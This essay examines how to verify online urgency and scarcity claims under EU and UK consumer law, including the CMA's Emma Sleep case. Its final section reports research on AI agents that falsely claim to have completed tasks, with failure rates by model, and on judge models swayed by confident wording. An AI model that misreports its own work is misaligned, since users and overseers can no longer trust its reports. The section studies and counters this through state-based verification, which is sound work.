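European authorities can already ask for such evidence. Under Article 12 of the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, courts or authorities must be able to require a trader to show that a factual claim is accurate, where this is appropriate given the interests of everyone involved. If the trader provides too little evidence or none, the court or authority can treat the claim as inaccurate. The EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities also lets authorities obtain documents and data, demand information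 from other companies and inspect premises. They can also make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary, which helps with shops that recognise investigators.

In 2008, while still in the EU, the UK adopted the directive's rule on evidence for court cases. The CMA can also demand information from a business by written notice, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine one that fails to comply.

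Under a rule like Article 12, an authority can ask a shop for evidence of a claim that no outsider can test, such as a viewer count from the shop's server, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the shop has none. This reduces misses, but it creates a new kind of false alarm, because an honest shop that kept no records could have a true claim treated as inaccurate.

Ordinary customers can't demand a shop's order log, but a consumer who sues usually has to prove that the claim was false. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a set of recommendations from the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, calls for adjusting the burden of proof for consumers. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) wants services to keep design logs and run fairness tests to demonstrate compliance. A design log could show that a viewer count was ungrounded if it recorded that the number came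 from a random number generator, but checking whether "Only 3 left" was accurate at noon last Tuesday would require a stock log.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it, and either could change the text. As drafted, it would apply twelve months after entering into force.

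Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing or running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or is otherwise likely to distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms, while the new one would apply to every trader with an online interface. A separate list would name designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it without a new law.

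The proposed ban on dark patterns would include false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The 2005 directive's list of banned practices already includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the customer. The Commission writes that the proposal carries over the substance of that list.

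Even under a ban on false scarcity claims, an authority would have to show that "Only 3 left" was false, or make the shop show that it was true. Article 10(1) might help with ungrounded claims, since its test is whether an interface is *likely* to deceive. A page that generates its viewer count at random seems likely to deceive people even if the number is occasionally right. Courts might not accept this reading of the draft.

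The proposal could make a bigger difference to who investigates. Each member state now enforces its own version of the 2005 directive. The Commission wants to handle some cases itself, and according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly, without national versions. Article 30(4) would let it investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", under powers in a separate proposal on cooperation between consumer authorities. It could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

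Two other parts of the plan are relevant to hidden evidence. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists an outright ban on conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Showing honest pages only to suspected investigators would presumably break that ban. Companies based outside the EU would also have to appoint a legal representative inside it, according to *Онлайн-магазинам у ЄС хочуть заборонити тиснути на покупців фальшивим ажіотажем* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Authorities would then at least have someone to ask for the records.

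*Digital fairness* (2025), a response that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE published before the proposal came out, argued that a new act would duplicate existing rules and that Europe needed enforcement instead. The argument is fairly good where claims are plainly false, because the 2005 directive already bans them and lets authorities ask for evidence. But central investigations are a form of enforcement, and the Commission needs a new law to carry them out if it can only enforce directly applicable rules.

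### Objections to demanding records

The most obvious objection to a duty to keep records is the burden on businesses. In *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, warns of disproportionate burdens. It is objecting to the whole proposal, but keeping records could add to the work of a small shop with no technical staff.

The extra work should be small for a shop whose page uses its real stock data, since that data only needs saving. A shop with 200 stock changes a day, at 100 bytes each, would produce about 7 megabytes a year. A shop that doesn't track its stock could avoid the duty by not displaying stock numbers. The hardest case is an owner who counts three lamps on a shelf, truthfully types "Only 3 left" and keeps no log. It would be unfair to treat this owner like a shop that makes up its numbers, and an authority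 could accept a photograph or a supplier's invoice in place of a log.

Lawmakers could also limit any routine duty to larger shops. This might still cover much of the problem, because Mathur and colleagues found that dark patterns were more common on popular sites. But their finding concerns dark patterns in general, and small shops may be just as likely to make false urgency or scarcity claims.

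The expected benefits are large but hard to compare with this cost. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Закон і Бізнес puts consumers' annual losses from unfair online practices at €10.3 billion. The harm prevented can't exceed the total harm, so the two figures must count different things. Both cover far more than false urgency and scarcity, including subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

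Companies may also object that sales and stock records are trade secrets. This objection is weak when the shop has already published the number. If a shop truthfully shows every visitor that twelve people bought a lamp today, the order log for that lamp reveals little more about that day's sales. Emails about future prices are more sensitive. An authority can address much of this concern by keeping the records confidential and requesting only those for the products and dates it needs.

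A shop that invents customers on a product page may also invent them in its order log. But a false log is harder to maintain than a false message, because the payment company has a record of how many people paid and the supplier has a record of how many lamps it delivered. The payment records would expose invented sales. An investigator can also check for missing sales by buying a few lamps under another name and seeing whether the orders appear in the log.

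A shop could make later changes to its sales log detectable by sending the authority a hash of the log every night. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The authority couldn't read the sales from the hash, but if it later obtained the log, it could check whether anyone had edited the log since. This wouldn't catch a sale that was false when the shop first entered it.

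Viewer counts would remain the hardest claims to verify. No bank or supplier records who looked at a product page, and a shop that invents the count could also invent the visitor log behind it. An authority would probably have to inspect the program on the shop's server that produces the number.

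## Messages that are true but misleading

On 4 February 2022, Emma Sleep told visitors to its British website that one of its single mattresses was in high demand and had been viewed 6,458 times in the last 24 hours. According to the High Court's *Consent Order* (2026) in the CMA's case against the company, Emma sold seven of those mattresses that day and had no shortage of stock. The order doesn't suggest that the number of views was wrong. A tester who traced the number to an accurate counter would have passed it, even though customers had no need to hurry.

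### The CMA's eight examples

The CMA's 2023 *Urgency claims and price reduction claims* describes eight urgency claims that risk breaking consumer law. Some are plainly untrue, but others may be literally accurate.

| | What the customer reads | What is actually the case | Are the words true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The offer ends tonight | The offer continues | No |
| 2 | The offer ends tonight | It ends, and a similar offer starts | Yes |
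| 3 | There are three minutes left to check out | The clock restarts at zero, or when the customer refreshes the page | No |
| 4 | Stock is low | There is no shortage, or the shop will restock shortly | No in the first case, yes in the second |
| 5 | Ten people are looking at this | They are, but the shop has plenty | Yes |
| 6 | 20 people are looking at this now | 20 people looked in the past hour | No |
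| 7 | 200 people bought this in the past hour | Ten did, and 190 bought other models of the brand | No |
| 8 | 100 sold in 24 hours | The 24 hours were last month | Yes |

Earlier tests were built to catch untrue claims like these. The CMA later fined Wayfair for the first. The sixth is a grounded claim with the wrong time window, since the number comes from real visits but the message misstates when they happened.

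The CMA's second example is a hypothetical shop that takes 50% off one product from 1 to 7 May, then 50% off everything, including that product, from 8 to 14 May. *The Time is Ticking* (Tiemessen, 2022), a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, describes a very similar case on the mattress site leesa.com. In February the site had an "Extended Presidents Day Sale", and by 10 March the same offer had become a "March Mattress Sale".

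The timer rule set out earlier would catch both shops, because it compares prices and ignores the name of the sale. So whether the second example is true depends on how the tester writes its truth condition. The message is true if "the offer ends tonight" means that a promotion with a certain name will stop, but false if it means that the product will cost more tomorrow. The eighth example works the same way, because most people will take "100 sold in 24 hours" to mean the last 24. The CMA adds that a correction elsewhere on the page probably wouldn't help, since the headline would still deceive people.

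The fifth example is harder because "ten people are looking at this" is true on any reasonable reading when ten people are looking. The CMA objects to it because customers will conclude that they could miss out if they wait.

### The legal test

UK law covers such conclusions as well as the words. *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors* (Richards, 2026), a High Court judgment of 30 July, quotes the two-part test from the 2008 regulations that applied to Emma. A commercial practice meets the first part if it contains false information, or if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct". It meets the second part if it causes, or is likely to cause, that consumer to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

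Decisions short of a purchase also count. Emma and the CMA agreed that these include clicking on a product description or adding a mattress to the basket. The test is based on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, rather than on people who rush or don't read. A judge can decide what such a person would think without hearing from experts.

The checks described so far compare a message with stock, prices or orders, so they can only test whether its information is false. Whether a true message deceives depends on what people believe after reading it, which researchers could study by asking a few hundred visitors what they expect to happen if they wait until Monday. To find out whether the message changes decisions, they could show it to a random half of visitors and compare what the two halves do.

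The UK also has a narrower ban on falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a limited time. The law firm TLT's *CMA secures High Court Order against Emma Sleep over misleading sales promotions* (2026) explains that a 2024 Act widened the ban by removing the word "very" before "limited". An authority must still show that the claim was false and that the shop made it to get an immediate decision. A shop like the one in the second example could argue that its offer did end, and the CMA might then have to rely on the broader test.

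### Turning an impression into a rule

A tester can make some misleading impressions checkable by writing down what the customer will conclude and giving that conclusion its own truth condition. For "ten people are looking at this", the conclusion is that the product may be gone if the customer waits. That depends on how long the stock will last:

$$\text{days of stock} = \frac{\text{units in stock}}{\text{units sold per day}}$$

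The court order doesn't include the number of single mattresses Emma had. If it had 210, they would have lasted 30 days at seven sales a day, and a delivery within that time would have removed any need to hurry. This calculation doesn't use the number of views, but Emma's website triggered its high-demand messages by counting visits. The threshold was either 500 visits or two, depending on the version of the site.

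The CMA has used a similar approach in settlements. Its *Wowcher Group* (2023) case page records that the daily-deals site Wowcher signed undertakings on 15 July 2024 to use only clear and accurate timers and scarcity claims. The timers also must not give customers the false impression that they have to act quickly. According to Lewis Silkin's *CMA issues update in Wowcher dark patterns investigation* (2024), a message such as "only 2 remaining!" has to match Wowcher's stock, and "In high demand!" has to reflect both the deal's sales and its popularity compared with similar deals.

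The second requirement removes the vagueness that makes such messages hard to test. Wowcher can't say this about everything it sells, since not every deal can be more popular than similar ones. Anyone with the sales figures could check this, though they would still have to decide which deals are similar. (Wowcher also agreed to refunds that the CMA expected to exceed £4 million, but these were for a membership that customers had joined through a pre-ticked box.)

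Emma's settlement goes further. The company admitted that its timers, high-demand messages and "limited-time" discounts had broken the law, and it gave the court undertakings about future ones. It may not use a countdown timer if it offers a "substantially similar" promotion on the same product, or a close substitute, within 28 days after the timer ends, or 21 days for Black Friday sales. Emma must also state prominently what will change when each timer reaches zero.

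This sets the period w, which the timer rule left for the tester to choose. It doesn't set a number for how similar two promotions must be, so people could still argue about whether a 40% discount and a 30% one that follows it are too similar. Emma must also give the CMA data on every timer and high-demand claim it showed in the five months from 20 June 2026, which an outside tester wouldn't have.

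Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) describes the settlement as a benchmark for online retailers and the order as drawing a clear line between legitimate pressure and unlawful manipulation. That seems too strong. The undertakings bind only Emma, and because both sides consented to them, nobody had to defend the 28-day figure before a judge.

### One sale at full price for every two at a discount

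In June 2026, a judge examined another numerical rule from the same case, in a trial about reference prices, such as the £1,000 in "Was £1,000, now £500". The CMA (2026) announced shortly before the trial that the parties had settled the claims about timers and high-demand messages on 22 May. A reference price can mislead even when it is accurate in that the shop did offer the product at £1,000.

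Emma had already accepted that it should offer a mattress at the reference price for at least as long as at the discounted price. The CMA wanted the court to add a condition about sales. For every two mattresses that Emma sold at the discount, it would have to sell one at the reference price. If F is the number sold at full price and D the number sold at a discount, the rule is

$$F \ge \frac{D}{2}$$

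so at least a third of all sales would be at full price. The CMA accepted some exceptions, including special terms for clearance sales and a 15% margin of error in case a discount sold better than expected.

The CMA argued that customers who pay the same as almost everyone else are paying the normal price, and that a shop misleads them by calling it a bargain. Emma's sales figures give this argument some force. Between September 2023 and February 2024, these were the shares for its four leading lines:

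| Mattress | Share of time at full price | Share of sales at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 93% | 3.7% |
| Premium | 67% | 0.02% |
| Original | 56% | 4.9% |
| Next Gen Premium | 51% | 1.0% |

According to the order log, hardly anyone paid full price for the Hybrid. But a tester who only visited the website would have seen that price on most days and probably concluded that it was genuine.

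Richards refused to impose the rule. He held that an average consumer wants to know whether the higher price was realistic, and isn't competing to pay less than some fixed share of other customers. He imagined Emma offering a mattress at £1,000 for three months, sincerely believing the price was fair, while a competitor sells a comparable one for £800. Emma sells none, then cuts the price to £750 and sells 100 on the first day. Under the CMA's approach, all 100 buyers have been misled, but the judge thought they could reasonably feel they had benefited from waiting. He accepted that £1,000 would become less realistic if the promotion ran for many weeks.

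In that example the ratio produces a false alarm. The honest shop differs from a dishonest one with the same sales in that it believed it could sell significant numbers at £1,000. Richards considered that belief relevant to whether a reference price is genuine, and called the CMA's decision to leave it out a flaw in its approach. The CMA had also chosen a procedure without cross-examination, so nobody had questioned Emma's co-founder about his evidence that the full prices were good value.

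Emma's internal documents didn't settle whether it intended to deceive customers. Its pricing guidelines told staff to "go for high-price high-discount all the time" in countries where they saw no legal risk. The CMA took this as a plan to deceive. The judge thought it could also describe a company that advertised as many discounts as the law allowed, and he would not reject that innocent explanation without cross-examination. Testers may therefore be unable to establish a company's intent from its internal documents.

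The size of the possible penalties also counted against the rule. Breaching a court order could have led to fines based on turnover and to criminal penalties, even if Emma had misled nobody. In early 2025 Emma had changed its pricing, moving from seven discounted mattresses for every full-price one to one discounted mattress for every two at full price. It estimated that its net revenue fell by 40% to 60% that quarter. The judge could not find that the change had caused the fall, but thought it disproportionate to make Emma run the risk.

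Richards did not find that Emma's reference prices were honest, and the company admitted several breaches, including cases where it had sold too few mattresses at full price to show that customers were willing to pay it. Those breaches gave him the power to make an order, and he left the parties to negotiate different terms before a further hearing in the autumn. One of Emma's suggestions was a ratio of 1 to 19, or 5% of sales at full price. Emma Sleep (2026) welcomed the judgment as a rejection of "rigid numerical thresholds", but the judge rejected only the CMA's ratio and ones close to it.

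The 28-day rule tests its claim more directly than the sales-count rule does. A countdown timer implies that an offer will end, and the 28-day rule checks whether it did. A reference price implies that the higher price was realistic, but counting sales gives only indirect evidence of that. A low count is still a good reason to investigate. The CMA may need such formulas less often in future, because its newer powers let it fine a company for past conduct without setting a numerical rule for later conduct, as TLT's *CMA v Emma Sleep* points out.

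### Do timers change what people buy?

The second part of the legal test concerns customers' decisions, and Tiemessen tested experimentally how false timers affect those decisions. He asked 245 people to choose an office chair from an invented online shop, using an imaginary work budget of $300. The shop sold a black chair and a grey one, identical apart from colour, for $260 each. One group saw only these prices. A second group saw the grey chair marked as reduced from $320. The third saw the same discount with a seven-minute countdown, which restarted whenever a participant refreshed the page or moved to another.

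| Group | People | Chose the grey chair |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 75 | 17.3% |
| Discount | 91 | 56.0% |
| Discount and false timer | 79 | 45.6% |

The discount had a large effect, though both chairs cost the same. Adding the timer seems to have made the grey chair slightly less popular, but the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the timer's true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 5. No one in the timer group gave the countdown as a reason for choosing the grey chair, and a few avoided the chair because the offer looked fake.

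*The Time is Ticking* (2023), a short conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that deceptive timers can cause a fear of missing out. Among people who chose the grey chair, this fear averaged 2.7 on a seven-point scale with no offer, 3.9 with the discount, and 4.4 with both the discount and the timer. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant. Those groups differed in the discount as well as the timer, so the fear may have come mostly from the discount.

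The design also made it hard for a timer to have much effect. Participants had to buy a chair and weren't spending their own money, so the experiment could not show whether a countdown persuades people to buy something they otherwise wouldn't, or to buy it sooner. Of the 36 people in the timer group who chose the grey chair, 32 did so when the timer still showed more than six and a half minutes, which was nearly the full time.

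Other experiments give reason to doubt that timers are powerful. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals* describes experiments in which the marketing researchers Cait Lamberton and Hmurovic tried to show that offers with short deadlines raise online sales. None of the experiments showed this. They tested time-limited offers in general, but the result is relevant to false ones because a false timer looks the same to a customer as a true one. Its falsity can affect a first purchase only if the customer suspects it, and then it will probably put them off.

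False timers may still be unlawful even if timers don't increase sales. A timer that gets people to click on a mattress they would have scrolled past has already changed a decision in the legal sense. The judge in the Emma case took it as agreed that the company's admitted breaches, including its urgency messages, had changed such decisions or were likely to.

### Useful information or unfair pressure

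Online sellers tend to consider urgency and scarcity messages acceptable if they are true. *Countdown Timers for Ecommerce in 2026*, a blog post by Funnelish, calls a countdown to a real deadline, or a stock message based on real inventory, "honest and genuinely useful to shoppers". Funnelish makes software for online sellers, so it has an obvious interest in this view, but there is a good argument for it. Someone who plans to buy a mattress next week would want to know that the price goes up on Sunday. A shop that hid its deadlines to avoid pressuring anyone would leave its customers worse informed.

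A shop can also follow a standard based on truth, because it can check whether its timer matches the end of its sale, but it can't know which visitors will find the timer stressful. Discussing Emma's instruction to give customers reasons to see each sale as a unique opportunity, Richards writes that persuading people a deal is good is not necessarily deceptive if the deal really is good.

The opposing view is that pressure can wrong a customer without any falsehood. Some of Tiemessen's participants came close to this view when he asked them about deceptive timers. One said that such timers put customers under stress and "maybe do not leave them enough time" to decide well. Mathur and colleagues' broad definition of dark patterns is compatible with this view, as is the proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on designs likely to "deceive or manipulate". The CMA supports it only in part, since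 its examples name "unfair pressure" as a problem alongside misleading claims, but only where the timer is also untrue. Emma's undertakings do restrict one kind of pressure that needs no false words, by barring its timers from using flashing text or other design elements that convey an "unwarranted sense of urgency".

The clearest case for this view is a real deadline that serves only to hurry people. Suppose a shop gives each new customer 30% off a mattress for seven minutes and never offers it again. The timer is accurate, but most people buy a mattress only every seven or eight years, and seven minutes is too short to compare three shops. A false timer would do less harm to a careful customer, who could spend the afternoon comparing prices and still get the discount in the evening.

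A defender of the truth standard could reply that the discount really does end in seven minutes, so the customer is better off knowing, and any complaint should be about the deadline rather than the message. That is a fair reply when the shop has an independent reason for the deadline, such as a supplier's offer that expires, but it is much weaker when the shop created the deadline in order to display it.

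If messages only need to be true, a checking tool has done enough when it reports that the price went up after the timer ended, as long as it also tests what the message obviously implies. Otherwise, the same sale could pass under a new name. If pressure matters too, reporting that the timer is accurate could make things worse, because a green tick beside the seven-minute timer would give customers confirmation that they need to hurry.

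A tool could partly satisfy both sides by replacing the message with the facts behind it. Emma's customers would have read that seven people bought the mattress that day and that plenty were left, instead of seeing "High Demand" and 6,458 views. The tool would need the shop's records to do this, and it wouldn't help with the seven-minute discount, because there the facts themselves put the customer under pressure.

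## Checking AI agents' reports against the state they leave behind

An airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the airline's database has no record of either. Advani (2026) uses this example in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* to introduce a study of agents that report success after failing.

The agent's message is a completion claim, a statement that it has done its task. A false completion claim is probably the false AI statement most like a fake countdown timer. Both are definite, and a tester can check either one afterwards without knowing what produced it. Once the agent stops, anyone with access to the database can check whether the task was done.

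Checking an agent's report is often easier than checking a shop's claims from outside, because the company that runs the agent usually owns the database the agent works on. The company can copy the database before the agent starts and compare it with the copy afterwards.

### One report, checked claim by claim

Suppose the owner of a lamp shop tells an agent, "Cut the price of the grey lamp from $45 to $40, and refund $5 on order 1182. Change nothing else." The agent stops and writes, "All done! I lowered the price, left the other products alone, refunded the $5 and double-checked the price list."

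| Claim | Truth condition | What the owner finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowered the price | The grey lamp costs $40 in the final price list | It costs $40 | True |
| It left the other products alone | Every other price is the same before and after | The black lamp has also gone from $45 to $40 | False |
| It refunded the $5 | The payment records contain a new $5 refund on order 1182 | There is no new refund | False |
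| It double-checked the price list | The agent reopened the list after changing it | The records don't show who opened the list | Unchecked |

The owner needed the earlier copy of the price list to see that the second claim was false, because two lamps at $40 don't look odd in the final list alone. The fourth claim is about what the agent did along the way, so only a log of its actions could confirm or refute it. "All done!" is false because the agent did only part of the work.

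### Writing the check first

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, set out this comparison formally. T is the task statement, and E₀ is the initial state of the files and data. The trajectory τ is the sequence of messages and tool calls that the agent makes. Carrying out τ on E₀ produces the final state, E_f. A verifier V then judges the attempt:

$$E_0 \xrightarrow{\ \tau\ } E_f, \qquad V(\tau, E_0, E_f) \in \{\text{PASS},\ \text{FAIL},\ \text{no verdict}\}$$

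For some tasks, V receives only part of this evidence, such as the final files. V checks the work, not the agent's report, so a run contains a false completion claim when the agent claims success but a correct verifier returns FAIL.

In the Veritas system, a coding agent writes V from T and E₀ alone, before anyone has attempted the task. The order matters for the same reason that a tester should decide how long to watch a discount before looking at the results. Someone who has already read "All done! I lowered the price" may check only the grey lamp, find it at $40 and stop. They may also lower their standard to fit what the agent produced. A verifier written in advance holds every attempt to the same standard, but its author has to foresee every acceptable way of doing the task.

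The coding agent must follow three rules about evidence. Each check has to use evidence that V will receive. If comparing the initial and final states can settle a requirement, V must go by that comparison, whatever the trajectory shows. If no evidence can settle a requirement, V has to declare it unchecked. The second rule is needed because an agent can easily write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything. In one customer-service task, a verifier written without these rules passed a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity check. The Veritas verifier failed the same run.

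Zhang and colleagues compared these verdicts with the official ones on four benchmarks, using Cohen's kappa and counting a missing verdict as an error. Kappa was 0.79 on customer-service tasks, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven general-purpose coding tools running the same model. It was only 0.47 on demanding command-line tasks, where the verifiers erred mostly by being too strict and accepted just 45% of known correct solutions. An owner who relied on such a verifier would often accuse an agent of a false report when the report was true.

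### How often agents report work they haven't done

Advani took 9,876 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline, retail and telecoms customers. A program had already compared each final database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs had failed. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of success, using phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and for admissions such as "I cannot". By this measure, 616 runs ended in a false claim of success, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

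This method can count a true statement as false success because it doesn't check each sentence against the database. For example, an agent might cancel an order when the shop's policy required it to refuse, then truthfully write "your order has been cancelled." The run would still fail. A human reviewer agreed with 92 of 100 false-success labels after reading the full runs, so this probably isn't common, but the 36% is best read as an estimate.

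A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem because its agents write either "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs with one of these entries, and in 1,425 of them (76%) the agent had written "success". The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" all 2,602 times they reported a status. Their status is an ungrounded claim, much like a stock number that someone typed into a shop's page.

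In the telecoms part of τ²-bench, where the simulated customers could check the state themselves, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail parts. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed this and it produced just 15 cases.

Newer agents also claim to have finished tasks they failed when they control robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. A separate program judged the physical result, but the agent did not see the verdict and had to decide for itself when it had finished. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its failed runs.

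People who use these agents see the claims but not the failures, so the percentage of completion claims that are false matters more to them. It was 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex. In 100 typical runs, Claude Code would fail about 30 times and claim success in about 25 of those.

Many of the failures were visible in images the agents already had. Bai and colleagues showed the final images to a fresh AI judge, which recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model with a clean context. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

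Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, ran a similar test with 25 robot tasks. Their agents end an attempt with a "done" command that has a true-or-false field for success, and a hidden verifier then judges the result. An overclaim reports success after a failure, and an underclaim reports failure after a success. These are the failed attempts of the three strongest set-ups:

| Set-up | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
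|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |

Opus 5 overclaimed in 27% of its failures in Claude Code and 34% of its failures in the benchmark's software. However, more of its Claude Code attempts hit a time or action limit before it could report anything. Among the failures where it made a claim, it overclaimed 48% of the time in both.

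GPT-6 Astra in Codex overclaimed in 15% of its failures here and 71% of its failures in RUIBench, so the rate evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model. The true-or-false field may make it easier to admit failure, but RUIBench's agents could also give up, and the tasks, tools and robots differed too.

Underclaims were rare, occurring in two of 126 successful attempts. An agent can also finish the work and never report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 simulated household episodes and scored the state of the house separately from the final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the right state in about 40% of episodes. Doubao both reached the right state and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, often because it kept acting until it ran out of steps.

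### What users notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. An AI classifier found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. Of these, 679 (10.3%) were about agents misreporting their own actions. One user discovered that an agent had falsely reported updating one of 15 files. Another 213 descriptions (3.2%) were about agents misreporting their environment, such as what existed in it.

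These two kinds of misreport need different checks. "I updated the file" is a claim about a change, so a checker compares the states before and after. "There is no settings file in this folder" describes one moment, as "Only 3 left" does. Checking it requires a copy of the folder from when the agent made the statement, because the agent may create the file later.

The Reddit figures are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents misreport, because users who never discover the missing update don't post about it. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of the failures, and the users considered misreported actions among those that were severe but hard to notice. For such failures, users often proposed checking the agent's work by hand. One participant, describing a different failure, routinely read the list of changed lines in the code instead of trusting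 the agent's summary.

### Judges that read the agent's account

Checking by hand takes time, so companies often ask another AI model to read the record of a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges, with several different prompts, on 295 of the customer-service runs. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

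Confident language seems to have raised the judges' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with phrases such as "successfully processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs in which the agent reported failure, regardless of what had happened. Removing the agent's last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor.

A much simpler program, which Advani trained on word patterns from earlier runs, did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were wrong. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag 100 and catch about 50. The program never checks the state, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to inspect.

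Judges are more accurate when they can examine the machine itself. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that first reads the record of a run and then, if the record is inconclusive, opens files, runs commands or uses the application. On 361 desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with human evaluators 92.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% to 84.7% for judges that only read the record.

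An agent's own words seem to help a judge with some agents but not others. Cui and colleagues compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also saw the agent's text and actions. The extra material raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.3% for a much weaker agent whose text contained many errors. Both effects are small compared with the gain from examining the machine.

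### A check that never sees the account

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that verification must compare the observed state with the user's goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this.

When the main agent reports that it has finished, a second AI process starts. It receives the user's original instruction and access to the machine, but can't edit files. It isn't given the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, or the correct answer. It has to find the file or application named in the task on its own, and it doesn't accept evidence that exists only in a side file the main agent made. If it rejects the result, the main agent resumes work to fix the problem, up to three times.

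In one example, the agent had to add 14 events to a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar had saved only eight. The second process checked the calendar's data and rejected the work. A judge who relied on the agent's account or the downloaded file could easily have approved the work.

Yang and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 long computer tasks. The agent declared itself finished on 105 of them, with these final verdicts:

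| | Task fully done | Task not fully done |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed it | 28 | 68 |
| Check rejected it | 1 | 8 |

A rejection was good evidence of failure, since eight of the nine were correct. A pass was very weak evidence of success, because 29% of the tasks that passed were fully done, compared with 28% of all 105 tasks. The check caught 11% of the failures and raised false alarms on 3% of the successes.

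These final verdicts don't show the check's full benefit, because the agent had already repaired some of its work after earlier rejections. It went back to 28 tasks and fully completed six. Without the check, the share of tasks fully completed fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

The check missed so much because in most failures the agent had put the right file in the right place but with something wrong in it. The second process isn't given the correct answer, so it has to work it out from the same emails and documents the agent used. If it misreads them in the same way, it will approve the same mistake. Yang and colleagues judged that only 14 of the 68 wrong passes involved errors of form or location that such a check could have caught. The check did sometimes catch a wrong value. In one task, it rechecked the status of 40 sales leads and found one that the agent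 had taken from an out-of-date record.

Hiding the agent's account keeps a checker from being persuaded by it, but doesn't give the checker the right answer. A verifier with the expected values would catch far more, although someone would have to write a verifier for each task.

### When the evidence misleads

A screenshot may not show the state that matters. Yang and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet looks the same whether a cell contains a formula or a typed number, and that some of its rows may be hidden. A checker can find this out by reading the file. For a task such as editing a photograph, the picture on the screen is the result, so a checker has to look at it. A physical robot has no database of where everything is, so Bai and colleagues had a human operator judge their trials on a real robot.

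A log of successful actions doesn't prove that the task is done. Lyu and colleagues found failed attempts in which the robot had completed the movements it was told to make. Bai and colleagues told agents whether each grasp and placement had worked, but this brought no real improvement in false completion claims. There were 14 false claims in 60 runs without the feedback, 13 in 60 with it, and 15 in 60 when the system also retried failed actions. As shares of failed runs, these were 87.5%, 81.2% and 75.0%.

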